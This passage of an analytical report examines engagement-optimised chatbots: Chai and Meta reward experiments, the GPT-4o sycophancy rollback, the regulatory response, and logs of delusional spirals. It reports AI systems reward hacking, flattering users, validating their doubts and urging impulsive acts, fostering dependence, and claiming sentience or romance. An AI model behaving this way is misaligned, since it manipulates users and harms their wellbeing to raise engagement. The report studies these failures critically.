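A month later, *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) compared the safety of five Chai bots with their 30-day retention. The first was the bot trained on novels. The second had further training on safer literature, and the other three built on the second by learning from replies that users had rewritten. Each bot's safety score was the average probability that its replies were safe, as estimated by a toxicity classifier on 10,000 replies per bot.

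| Bot | Safety score | Retention compared with the first bot |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on novels | 50.5% | – |
| Safer literature added | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Safe user edits added | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| All user edits added | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| All user edits added, with a safety filter | 62.2% | +34.5% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that moderate filtering can improve both safety and retention. Adding the filter to the least safe bot raised retention by 7 points. But retention was also 7 points higher for the bot trained on all edits than for the one trained only on safe edits, which suggests that filtering can lower retention. The bot trained on all edits had more training data, so its advantage may have nothing to do with unsafe language. The paper gives no margins of error. If they were similar to those in the earlier retention test, chance could explain both gaps.

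The safety score mainly reflects offensive language, so a bot that encouraged someone to skip work and keep chatting could get a perfect score. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) used an even cruder measure, the share of words in conversations that appeared on a list of terms related to hate, self-harm, sex and violence. A patient conversation with someone who mentions self-harm would make the platform look less safe. A word count isn't enough to support the company's conclusion that its bot was safe to deploy.

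In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a bot that randomly picked one of three small language models to write each reply. Over 30 days, it had higher engagement and retention than a bot using OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. Random mixing may have helped by making conversations more varied, but the comparison was uneven because the small models had extra training on conversations and used Chai's reward model to choose replies. The paper describes neither step for GPT-3.5.

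The researchers concede that retention may not match what is "of true interest", but they propose measuring the average time people spend on the app instead. That is another measure of engagement, and like retention, it doesn't show whether users have become dependent. Their retention results also depend on when the test ends. Vicuna, one of the three small models, retained fewer users than the mixed bot at first but lost them more slowly. If those trends had continued, Vicuna would eventually have retained more users, so a company that ended the test at 30 days could choose a different bot from one that waited six months.

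## Meta's tests of user signals on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger

Chai's reward models chose among a chatbot's replies without changing the chatbot itself. Two teams at Meta used models of users' reactions to help train chatbots, then tested the results on the public. Han and colleagues rewarded versions of the Meta AI assistant for replies likely to receive a heart from users. Nie and colleagues worked on the characters that people create in Meta's AI Studio and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their project, CharacterFlywheel, went through 15 versions, and their paper is the fullest public account of a chatbot developed to increase engagement.

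### Training on hearts

Han's team chose hearts partly because people who left them tended to come back. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of replies that new users hearted on their first day, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8 percent higher. The same increase in thumbs-ups was associated with 5 percent higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7 percent lower odds. The team adjusted for how many messages people had sent on the first day, but not for how much they liked the assistant, which probably makes people more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

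The link between hearts and returning is also tiny in practice because hearts are so rare. The most successful version in the team's tests raised the share of messages with a heart by 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to return, this would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02 percent.

The team trained the reward model on a million logged replies. They raised the share of hearted replies to a tenth, because at the natural rate there would have been only about a thousand. Given one hearted and one unhearted reply, the model scored the hearted one higher about 85 percent of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier models also correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users hearted replies in live tests of those models.

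The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, both scored by reward models trained on expert annotations. The versions differed only in the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million messages in an A/B test.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
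|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

A 28 percent increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. That is too large to be chance, but the moderate version's gain is less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 19 percent. The calculation assumes that messages are independent, but one user can leave many hearts, so the true interval is probably wider.

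Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4 percent for the moderate version and 16 percent for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because the scale has no natural zero. Only differences between scores matter. If two replies have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

The aggressive version's drop of 0.25 therefore corresponds to annotators preferring the baseline's reply about 56 percent of the time. The share of unsafe answers to adversarial prompts also rose, from 11.4 percent to 12.7 percent.

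Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one sample, a user greets the assistant partway through a conversation, and the higher-scoring reply is "Hello! It was nice chatting with you", followed by a wish for a wonderful day. In another, a user is having a bad day. The baseline reply ends by asking what is on their mind, while the higher-scoring reply says that tough times are temporary and offers a list of resources.

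The researchers treat the goodbyes as reward hacking, but goodbyes explain little of the 28 percent increase in hearts. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. At that rate, raising their share from 0.72 to 2.8 percent would increase hearts by only about 2 percent. Warm closings without the word "bye" may have added more, but much of the increase probably came from the change in tone. The assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

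The researchers describe this mainly as a change of personality. But helpfulness fell as cheerfulness rose, so the change could equally be ingratiation, which is harder to detect than a bot's repeated goodbyes. The reward model could not have distinguished warranted praise from flattery very well, because it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. It also penalized appropriate refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward.

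The published A/B test results cover hearts but not whether people came back, even though hearts were chosen partly for their link with retention.

### The CharacterFlywheel cycle

Nie and colleagues made engagement the goal. They could not train on it directly, because training needs a score for each reply, while engagement can be measured only from the behavior of many people over several days. They compare the problem to climbing a mountain whose shape is unknown. Reward models estimate which changes will raise engagement, the team adjusts the chatbot slightly in that direction, and a live test shows whether engagement rose.

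Each cycle began with chats from the latest version. The team filtered them for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and adjusted the mix. For example, at least 10 percent of the samples had to be first turns, and no more than 3 percent could come from any one character. Trained annotators then chose the more engaging reply from each pair. They also marked needless refusals and stock replies, and rewrote poor replies.

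The team trained reward models to predict these choices, using the same formula as Han's helpfulness model. For each of many real messages, it generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one if its score passed a threshold. It trained the chatbot to imitate these replies, then used further training, including reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, to raise the chatbot's scores. If a new version passed offline checks, the team compared it with the current one in a seven-day A/B test, usually giving each 10 percent of the traffic.

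Users' reactions therefore played a smaller part in training than the project's goal suggests. The main reward came from paid annotators' opinions of what was engaging. Those opinions were hard to predict, and the latest reward model matched the annotators' choices in 74.6 percent of pairs from finished conversations and 65.0 percent of pairs from chats the annotators held themselves.

The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 matched 60.8 percent of the choices in that month's live chats but only 51.3 percent in December's, hardly better than guessing. Fresh conversations helped the chatbot too. In an A/B test of two models that differed only in their reinforcement learning prompts, the model trained on prompts from the latest version's chats had 10.6 percent more engagement depth than the one trained on prompts from older versions' chats.

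### Measuring breadth and depth

Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which people use the product. Engagement depth is the average amount of use among those who use it at all. If Y is 1 when person i is active in period d and 0 otherwise, and S is the person's total activity over the test, then for n people and D periods

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} Y_{i,d} \qquad\quad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of people with } S_i > 0}$$

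Nie and colleagues do not define activity exactly, but they give "average daily participation" and "total sends" as examples, so the periods are probably days and S is probably the number of messages a person sends. The lift is the percentage difference between people who got the new version and those who got the old one.

Suppose five people are in a group. One chats on all seven days and sends 60 messages, while the other four each chat on two days and send 10 messages. Breadth is 15 active days out of 35, or 43 percent, and depth is 100 / 5 = 20. If a new version drives away two of the light users, depth rises by a third, to 80 / 3 = 26.7, although nobody has written more. XiaoIce's turns per session had the same flaw. Here the loss shows up in breadth, which falls to 11 active days out of 35, or 31 percent.

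The table shows the results for the eight versions that Meta tested after the public launch in July 2024. The win rates show how often a reward model rated the new version's reply above the old one's, first on users' chats and then on internal chats by annotators and staff.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user chats | Win rate, internal chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
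| 9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The researchers report that seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, but their figures show that only six did. Each measure rose in seven versions, and the exception was a different version for each. Only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 improved both measures by more than the margin of error. The largest gains, 8.8 percent for breadth and 19.4 percent for depth, came from different versions.

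Even so, the gains are substantial. They would compound to about 21 percent in breadth and 74 percent in depth if each version replaced the one before and its effect lasted. A one-week test can't show that the effects last, since people may write more at first just because a character has changed. Chai's 30-day test is a reason for caution, because the bot that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest gain in retention.

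Some of the gains came mainly from pictures rather than conversation. Version 9 let users ask their characters for pictures, and this feature accounted for the version's entire 1.7 percent gain in breadth. In version 10, the characters began sending pictures without being asked, which the team considers the main reason for the further rise.

### Why the team didn't reward reactions directly

The team trained separate models to predict five things a user might do after a reply: continue the conversation within 10 minutes, send a heart, send a thumbs-up, send a thumbs-down, or write feedback about the reply. Most of these user-signal models were classifiers based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The team found four biases that made the models unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning.

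**Delayed feedback.** People tend to save their thumbs-up for the final answer. If the man with the failed bread asks for help, the bot may need to ask how long he let the dough rise. He will probably answer without rating the question, then give a thumbs-up to the advice that follows. A model trained on thumbs-ups learns to favor long, definite answers over clarifying questions, even though the question made the good answer possible. The discounted rewards in the MIT experiments pass some credit back to earlier replies, but a classifier that labels each reply separately does not.

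Users tend to give thumbs-ups at the end of conversations, where the bot's replies are full of thanks and good wishes. Han's team found the same pattern with hearts, and Nie and colleagues connect it to the sycophancy that OpenAI reported in ChatGPT.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image requests. A model can therefore predict reactions fairly well from the type of conversation alone. This does no harm when a developer compares several replies to the same message, because the type of conversation is the same for all of them. It matters when the developer uses a fixed threshold to choose which conversations the bot learns from, or when the bot can steer a chat toward the type that scores well.

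If the user was already happy in earlier turns, the models predict a good reaction to almost any reply. See and Manning's predictor of dissatisfaction had the same weakness.

The reward model trained on annotators' preferences was not entirely free of such problems, as it gave lower scores to replies in longer conversations. When the team used low average scores to find messages the bot struggled with, they selected four times too many from role-play and romantic chats. They switched to messages whose possible replies varied widely in score, because that variation shows a better reply is available.

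In the end, the team used only the models that predict whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and only as additional scores for ranking the replies that the chatbot would learn to imitate. As with reranking, this limits the damage a biased model can do. The two signals may also offset each other's faults, because a needless question that keeps the conversation going rarely earns a thumbs-up, and a warm goodbye that earns one probably ends the conversation. Chai's largest gain in retention came from a similar combination of signals, which were whether the user continued the conversation and whether they refrained from asking for another reply.

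However, none of the published A/B tests isolates the effect of adding these signals. The gains in engagement therefore show that the whole process worked, but they provide little evidence about whether users' reactions contributed.

### The failure of version 12

Version 12, from November 2024, looked like the best one yet based on scores from the reward model for users' chats. Its replies scored higher than the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons. On internal chats, the win rate was only 43.7 percent. In the live test, depth fell by 2.9 percent and breadth hardly changed.

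Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot toward unusual replies that the reward model scored too highly, as happened with untested words in the MIT experiments. This time, though, the chatbot was fluent, and people used it slightly less.

Retraining the reward model on each new version's replies should make this less likely. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the idea in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using small models and a much larger reward model in place of human judges. Over four rounds, the reward models became harder to exploit and the chatbots improved, but the gains shrank after the third round, and no method they tried eliminated exploitation. Keeping all the preference data from earlier rounds helped the most, and restarting from the original chatbot each round was also reliable. Meta's team kept its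 old data and trained each version from the same Llama model, but still had problems in its twelfth round.

After version 12, the team decided to keep win rates below 65 percent, ideally around 60, and to treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. The researchers write that versions 13 to 15 followed these limits and that engagement recovered, which they take as support for the rule.

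Their own figures don't support the 65 percent limit. Version 14 had a win rate of 68.1 percent on users' chats and the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11, at 66.5 percent, also did very well. Across the eight versions, the win rate on users' chats has almost no correlation with the change in depth (about 0.1). The gap between the two win rates looks more useful, since it was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other. But version 12 was the only clear failure, so any rule that singles it out will seem to work.

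It is also unclear how strong a case version 12's failure makes against using reactions as rewards. The researchers cite it as a reason for keeping the user-signal models out of reinforcement learning, but they don't say they had used those models to train version 12. In their small-scale study, the predicted chances of continuing and of a thumbs-up rose from version 7 to version 12. If that trend held for version 12 itself, these models would also have missed the problem.

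### Emoji, stock phrases and cheerfulness

Nie and colleagues also associate version 12 with a sharp rise in emoji, which they say they corrected by changing the annotators' guidelines and the training data. Their detailed results show only a small rise, from 15.9 percent of replies in version 11 to 16.7 percent in version 12. Both figures are lower than the 20.2 percent for version 10 and the 27.8 percent for version 1. The separate chart behind their claim may use a different set of messages.

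A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence that emoji use can increase during training. The team removed all emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so emoji could not raise a reply's score. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

The researchers conclude that the chatbot learned to use emoji from earlier turns in its training conversations, since language models tend to imitate the style of the text before them. This explains why the bot used emoji but not fully why it used more of them as training went on. The reward model may instead have given cheerful wording higher scores, and emoji use may have risen with it. Repeating the training on conversations without emoji would help distinguish the two explanations, but the researchers don't report doing this. In either case, removing an unwanted habit from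 the reward model's input isn't enough to prevent it.

The bot also overused stock phrases. "OMG" appeared in 4.14 percent of replies, or about twice in every 50, "LOL" in 3.3 percent and "mind blown" in 3.2 percent. A program that removed such phrases from the training data helped reduce them by 60 percent in live chats.

The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47.3 percent in version 1 to 63.0 percent in version 8, the last version with a published figure. The researchers count this as an improvement because replies also became less preachy over the same period. Most of the rise happened before the public launch, when the chatbot was learning from annotators and internal testers. The drift toward cheerfulness therefore doesn't require rewards based on users' reactions, and may also arise when people are asked to pick the more engaging of two replies.

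The team describes its process as self-correcting because bad habits in one version usually faded within a few more. This is plausible for refusals, poor formatting and broken instructions, which the team measured. The share of replies that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6 percent in version 2 to 5.8 percent in version 8. But the team doesn't list flattery, agreement with false beliefs or attempts to delay a goodbye among its measurements. If a new version had flattered users more and they had chatted more in response, that would have counted as a success under this process.

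### Engagement as both target and test

In CharacterFlywheel, annotators chose replies based on how engaging they were, the user-signal models predicted whether people would continue the conversation, and the final A/B test measured how much people used the product. Such a test is strong evidence that a new version caused a change in use, but it can't show that the change was good for users, because nothing in the process measures that independently. The researchers describe the product as centered on "entertainment, social connections and well-being", but they report no well-being outcomes, such as loneliness, sleep or time spent with other people.

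Safety checks covered part of this gap. Classifiers screened characters, messages and replies, and testers tried to provoke harmful behavior before each release. But these checks look for individual unsafe messages, so they can miss dependence that develops over many harmless ones. As with XiaoIce, such dependence would count as a success on both measures of engagement.

Companies can also increase engagement without improving the conversation. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* covers a Business Insider report about AI Studio characters that write to users first. According to the leaked guidelines, the project would help "improve re-engagement and user retention." A user who answers one of these messages would probably count as active that day. Diallo (2026) later reported in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* that the company was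 suspending teenagers' access worldwide while it developed a version limited to subjects like education, sport and hobbies.

The developers of Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, offer more evidence than Meta's researchers do that engagement is linked to well-being. *SAGE* (2026) describes how they tune the chatbot's instructions mainly to bring users back the next day, rejecting versions that do worse on tests of safety or sycophancy. They chose retention over a depression questionnaire because the app records it automatically, whereas questionnaires are a burden and many people stop answering them. They also cite a study of Ash's users in which heavier use was associated with greater improvement in symptoms of depression. But people who feel better may be more willing to keep using the app, and a link found among existing users may not hold once the developers select instructions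 for return visits.

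## The GPT-4o rollback and what companies and lawmakers did next

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it a few days later because the model had begun to flatter people. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are explicit feedback, and OpenAI made several other changes in the same update, so the case is only suggestive evidence about implicit reactions such as laughter or long messages. According to published accounts, return visits influenced which version OpenAI chose to release, but not the training itself.

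The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users quickly complained about unearned praise. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every chat. On Monday it began restoring an older version, which took about 24 hours.

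The model did worse than flatter people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It published a much more detailed account three days later.

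To update ChatGPT, OpenAI first trains the model to imitate a broad set of good responses, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These are based on whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Developers often test small changes separately, then combine them in one model.

The April update changed how OpenAI used feedback, how ChatGPT used its memory of a user, and how recent the training data was, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

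Changes that pass tests individually can still fail when combined, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.4 points above a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering reply 1 point higher. If developers add one new signal at 20 percent of the total weight, the honest reply still wins, by 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.12. If they add both at 20 percent each, the honest reply's lead becomes 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.16, so the flattering reply wins even though the primary signal still has 60 percent of the weight.

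The actual update was more complicated because it also involved memory and fresher data, which are not reward signals. OpenAI also didn't name the primary signal or give any weights in its accounts. It could test the effect of the thumbs reward by training the same update without it and measuring how much the model still flatters people, but neither account reports such an experiment. The blame OpenAI places on the thumbs reward is therefore an informed judgment by people who could see the training, and they called it an early assessment.

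There is also reason to doubt that the thumbs reward was the whole cause. OpenAI went back to a late-March version that employees called GG, which the company described as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose its gains in math, science and coding. If the thumbs reward first appeared in April, as the second account implies, something else had already made GG sycophantic.

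One plausible candidate is an older kind of feedback, in which ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), published in the Wall Street Journal, describes how OpenAI came to rely on such signals. ChatGPT collected millions of these choices a day, and employees called the training method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

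Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained heavily this way hardly improved on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning, according to Schechner and colleagues. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to the same question. Engineers kept using the method in later updates, although some employees had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

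These choices are explicit feedback too, and Meta's characters had also become more cheerful while learning mainly from choices between two replies.

### How the update passed its tests

The GPT-4o update generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as math, coding and personality, but none of the tests the company used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some of its researchers were working on related problems, including emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that gave bad encouragement to well-meaning users.

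The A/B test was also positive. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two responses, and their patterns of use. But the thumbs ratings were now also a reward in training, so good ratings in the test were weak evidence of quality.

The warning came from employees who spent time chatting with the model. OpenAI writes that some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off and some were concerned about changes in its tone and style, but that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found the model too eager to validate users and to keep the conversation going. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

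The lesson depends on which account is right. If the testers felt only a vague unease, OpenAI mainly needed a better test. If they had already identified the problem, OpenAI had the right diagnosis but gave more weight to the quantitative results. OpenAI accepts that it launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and that this was the wrong decision.

Fortune reported at the time a guess by Kelsey Piper, a writer at Vox, about why those users liked a model that so many people then complained about. People may prefer a flattering answer when they compare two side by side, but get irritated when every answer is flattering. This explains misleading votes well, but return visits less well, because people who grew tired of the flattery should have come back less often.

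### Return visits and the choice of version

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers built many versions of the April update and A/B tested the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. The standout, which employees called HH, became the April update. According to four employees, users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

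By then, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said tracking usage had been controversial when it began in early 2023. Researchers had previously cared about whether a demonstration was impressive, and some asked why it mattered whether people used the product.

Choosing HH resembles reranking, except that the candidates are whole models instead of single replies. Developers who build several versions and prefer the one with the best return rate can end up with a model that is unusually good at bringing people back, even if they never rewarded return visits in training. But users also preferred HH, so OpenAI might have chosen it anyway. The employees' account includes no figures for how much more often people returned.

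A version's return rate can rise even if it annoys more people than it attracts. Suppose 1,000 people test a version. It puts off 100 of them, who each use it one day less per week, while 50 come to depend on it and each use it five days more. Total use rises by 250 − 100 = 150 days a week, or 0.15 days per person, so the version looks like an improvement. Something like this could explain why HH tested well but drew complaints, though no published data confirm it. It's also possible that the people who complained online were unlike most users.

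Schechner and colleagues report that relying on user feedback significantly raised daily active users on OpenAI's internal dashboards, an increase that one person who had worked on the model called a "wow" bump. If this is right, explicit feedback can increase engagement without anyone rewarding engagement directly. But the evidence is one anonymous description, and ChatGPT was growing quickly at the time, so it is hard to separate the effect of the training from other causes of growth.

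OpenAI doesn't dispute that it tracks return visits. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, told the Times that they show ChatGPT is useful, and the company calls its aim "healthy engagement". Another spokesperson told the Journal that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing to make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable. The company also says it has adjusted its training to keep feedback from having too much influence.

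### What companies say they optimize for

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cares less about clicks and time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. This clearly departs from XiaoIce's target of more turns per session.

In the same statement, OpenAI says it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. HH did well on this kind of measure, but, as with XiaoIce, a high return rate could reflect either usefulness or dependence.

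After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is sensible because a person who enjoys flattering advice today may regret it next month. But long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than clicks. If OpenAI used return visits as a proxy, a version like HH could pass testing again.

Some of OpenAI's later actions fit its stated goals. It added reminders to take a break during long sessions, with one button marked "Keep chatting" and another marked "This was helpful". In May 2025, it promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. GPT-5, released in August, was less agreeable than GPT-4o. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.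 GPT-5 still failed to detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

The pressure to increase use continued. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users 5 percent by the end of the year.

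In December, Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and gave topping the LM Arena rankings as an example goal. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on such signals and could now benefit from the signals.

Neither memo proves that OpenAI returned to the methods behind the April update. A company can gain users by making its chatbot faster or more accurate, and Altman's memo concerned explicit feedback. But a target for daily users gives employees a reason to prefer the version that brings more people back, and OpenAI has not said publicly how much weight user feedback now has in training.

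OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, and said that 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still used it every day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people, and some of them protested. OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers, so the percentage is a poor measure of how many people liked it. When GPT-5 first replaced GPT-4o, one user told Altman to take the strong bonds people had formed with the older model "as a measure of success", but a psychiatrist could see the same bonds as a reason to worry.

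Anthropic has a more explicit written rule. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, the company asks Claude not to flatter people or optimize for engagement or reliance. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend who cares about someone is. Anthropic uses the document in training, so the rule is supposed to shape the model's habits and not just filter its replies. It may not succeed, since OpenAI's own guidelines already discouraged sycophancy when it released HH.

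### Laws on engagement and dependence

California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, regulates how companion chatbots behave. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that it is not human. Operators also need a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. None of these duties restricts the rewards used in training, so a company could train a chatbot to prolong conversations and still comply by adding the reminders and the procedure.

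An earlier version of the bill came closer to addressing the problem because it would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent a companion chatbot from encouraging increased engagement, usage or response rates. Legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. It covered what the chatbot does rather than how it was trained, but a company that rewarded long chats in training would have had trouble arguing that it had taken reasonable steps.

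In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services for comment. The draft would bar providers from making it a design goal to replace social interaction, control users' psychology, or induce addiction and dependence. It would also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and forbid providers from obstructing users who want to leave.

A ban on certain design goals could cover training rewards, since a reward expresses a goal as a number. It would apply most clearly to a developer who trained a chatbot to maximize the time users spend with it. The GPT-4o update would be a much harder case because, by OpenAI's account, nobody intended to make people dependent, and the company was rewarding approval, which sounds harmless. A rule about intentions can therefore fail to cover a chatbot that learns to encourage dependence as a side effect.

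U.S. state officials have also turned to existing law. In June 2026, several states subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation into users' safety (ABC News, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms*, 2026). *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's list of the subjects covered, which includes user engagement, user retention and model sycophancy. Documents on these subjects could show what OpenAI's public accounts do not, such as how much more often people returned to HH and how heavily OpenAI weighted the thumbs reward.

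On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency.

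The public record of the April update supports only part of these allegations. The Times's reporting indicates that OpenAI knew people were returning to HH more often and released it over its own team's objections. But the company also withdrew HH within days, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep people hooked on it. The states may not need to prove such a plan, because their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. A court could decide that charge without ruling on which rewards a company may use in training.

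## Which chatbot behaviors keep people talking: logs and user experiments

Companies rarely disclose the rewards they use in training, so outsiders can seldom trace a chatbot's behavior to a reward. But outsiders can find out which behaviors are associated with longer chats and return visits, and therefore which ones a reward for engagement would favor. Researchers have looked for these behaviors in the logs of heavy users and in experiments that randomly vary a chatbot's behavior.

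### Romance and claims of sentience

The 19 chat logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* came from people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or from their families. Many belonged to a support group for such users, and journalists referred others. About half the logs involved pseudoscientific discoveries, such as a way to travel faster than light. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067.

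The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing isolation or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored every message from 0 to 10 on how well it fit each relevant kind, and the researchers counted high scores as matches. They checked 560 messages by hand and found that some labels were much more reliable than others. Human raters confirmed 11 of the 12 messages that Gemini had labeled as romantic interest from the chatbot and 13 of the 14 labeled as claims of sentience, but only 4 of the 13 labeled as attributing grand significance to the user or the conversation.

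For each code, the researchers fitted this regression to the messages:

$$\log(\text{messages remaining}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{code present} + \beta_2 \times \text{share of chat completed} + \varepsilon$$

"Code present" is 1 if the message matches the code and 0 otherwise, and ε is the variation the formula doesn't explain. e^β₁ is the estimated ratio of the remaining conversation length after a message with the code to the remaining length after one without it, at the same relative point in a conversation. The ratio was more than 2 for romantic interest from either the user or the chatbot, and more than 1.5 for a chatbot's claims to be sentient.

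This doesn't show that romance prolongs a chat. The regression compares messages at the same relative point in their conversations, and at the halfway point a 1,000-message conversation has 500 messages left while a 100-message one has 50. It therefore mainly measures whether a code occurs in long conversations or short ones. Suppose nobody mentions love before message 200, and mentioning it has no effect on how long people stay. Every mention would still occur in a conversation of at least 200 messages, so the ratio would be well above 1.

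Differences between the participants could have the same effect, since the regression doesn't adjust for who was chatting. One person supplied 31 percent of all the messages. For the average participant, 9.1 percent of the chatbot's messages expressed romantic interest, compared with about 23 percent across all the logs, assuming that chatbots wrote half the messages. These messages were therefore concentrated in the larger logs.

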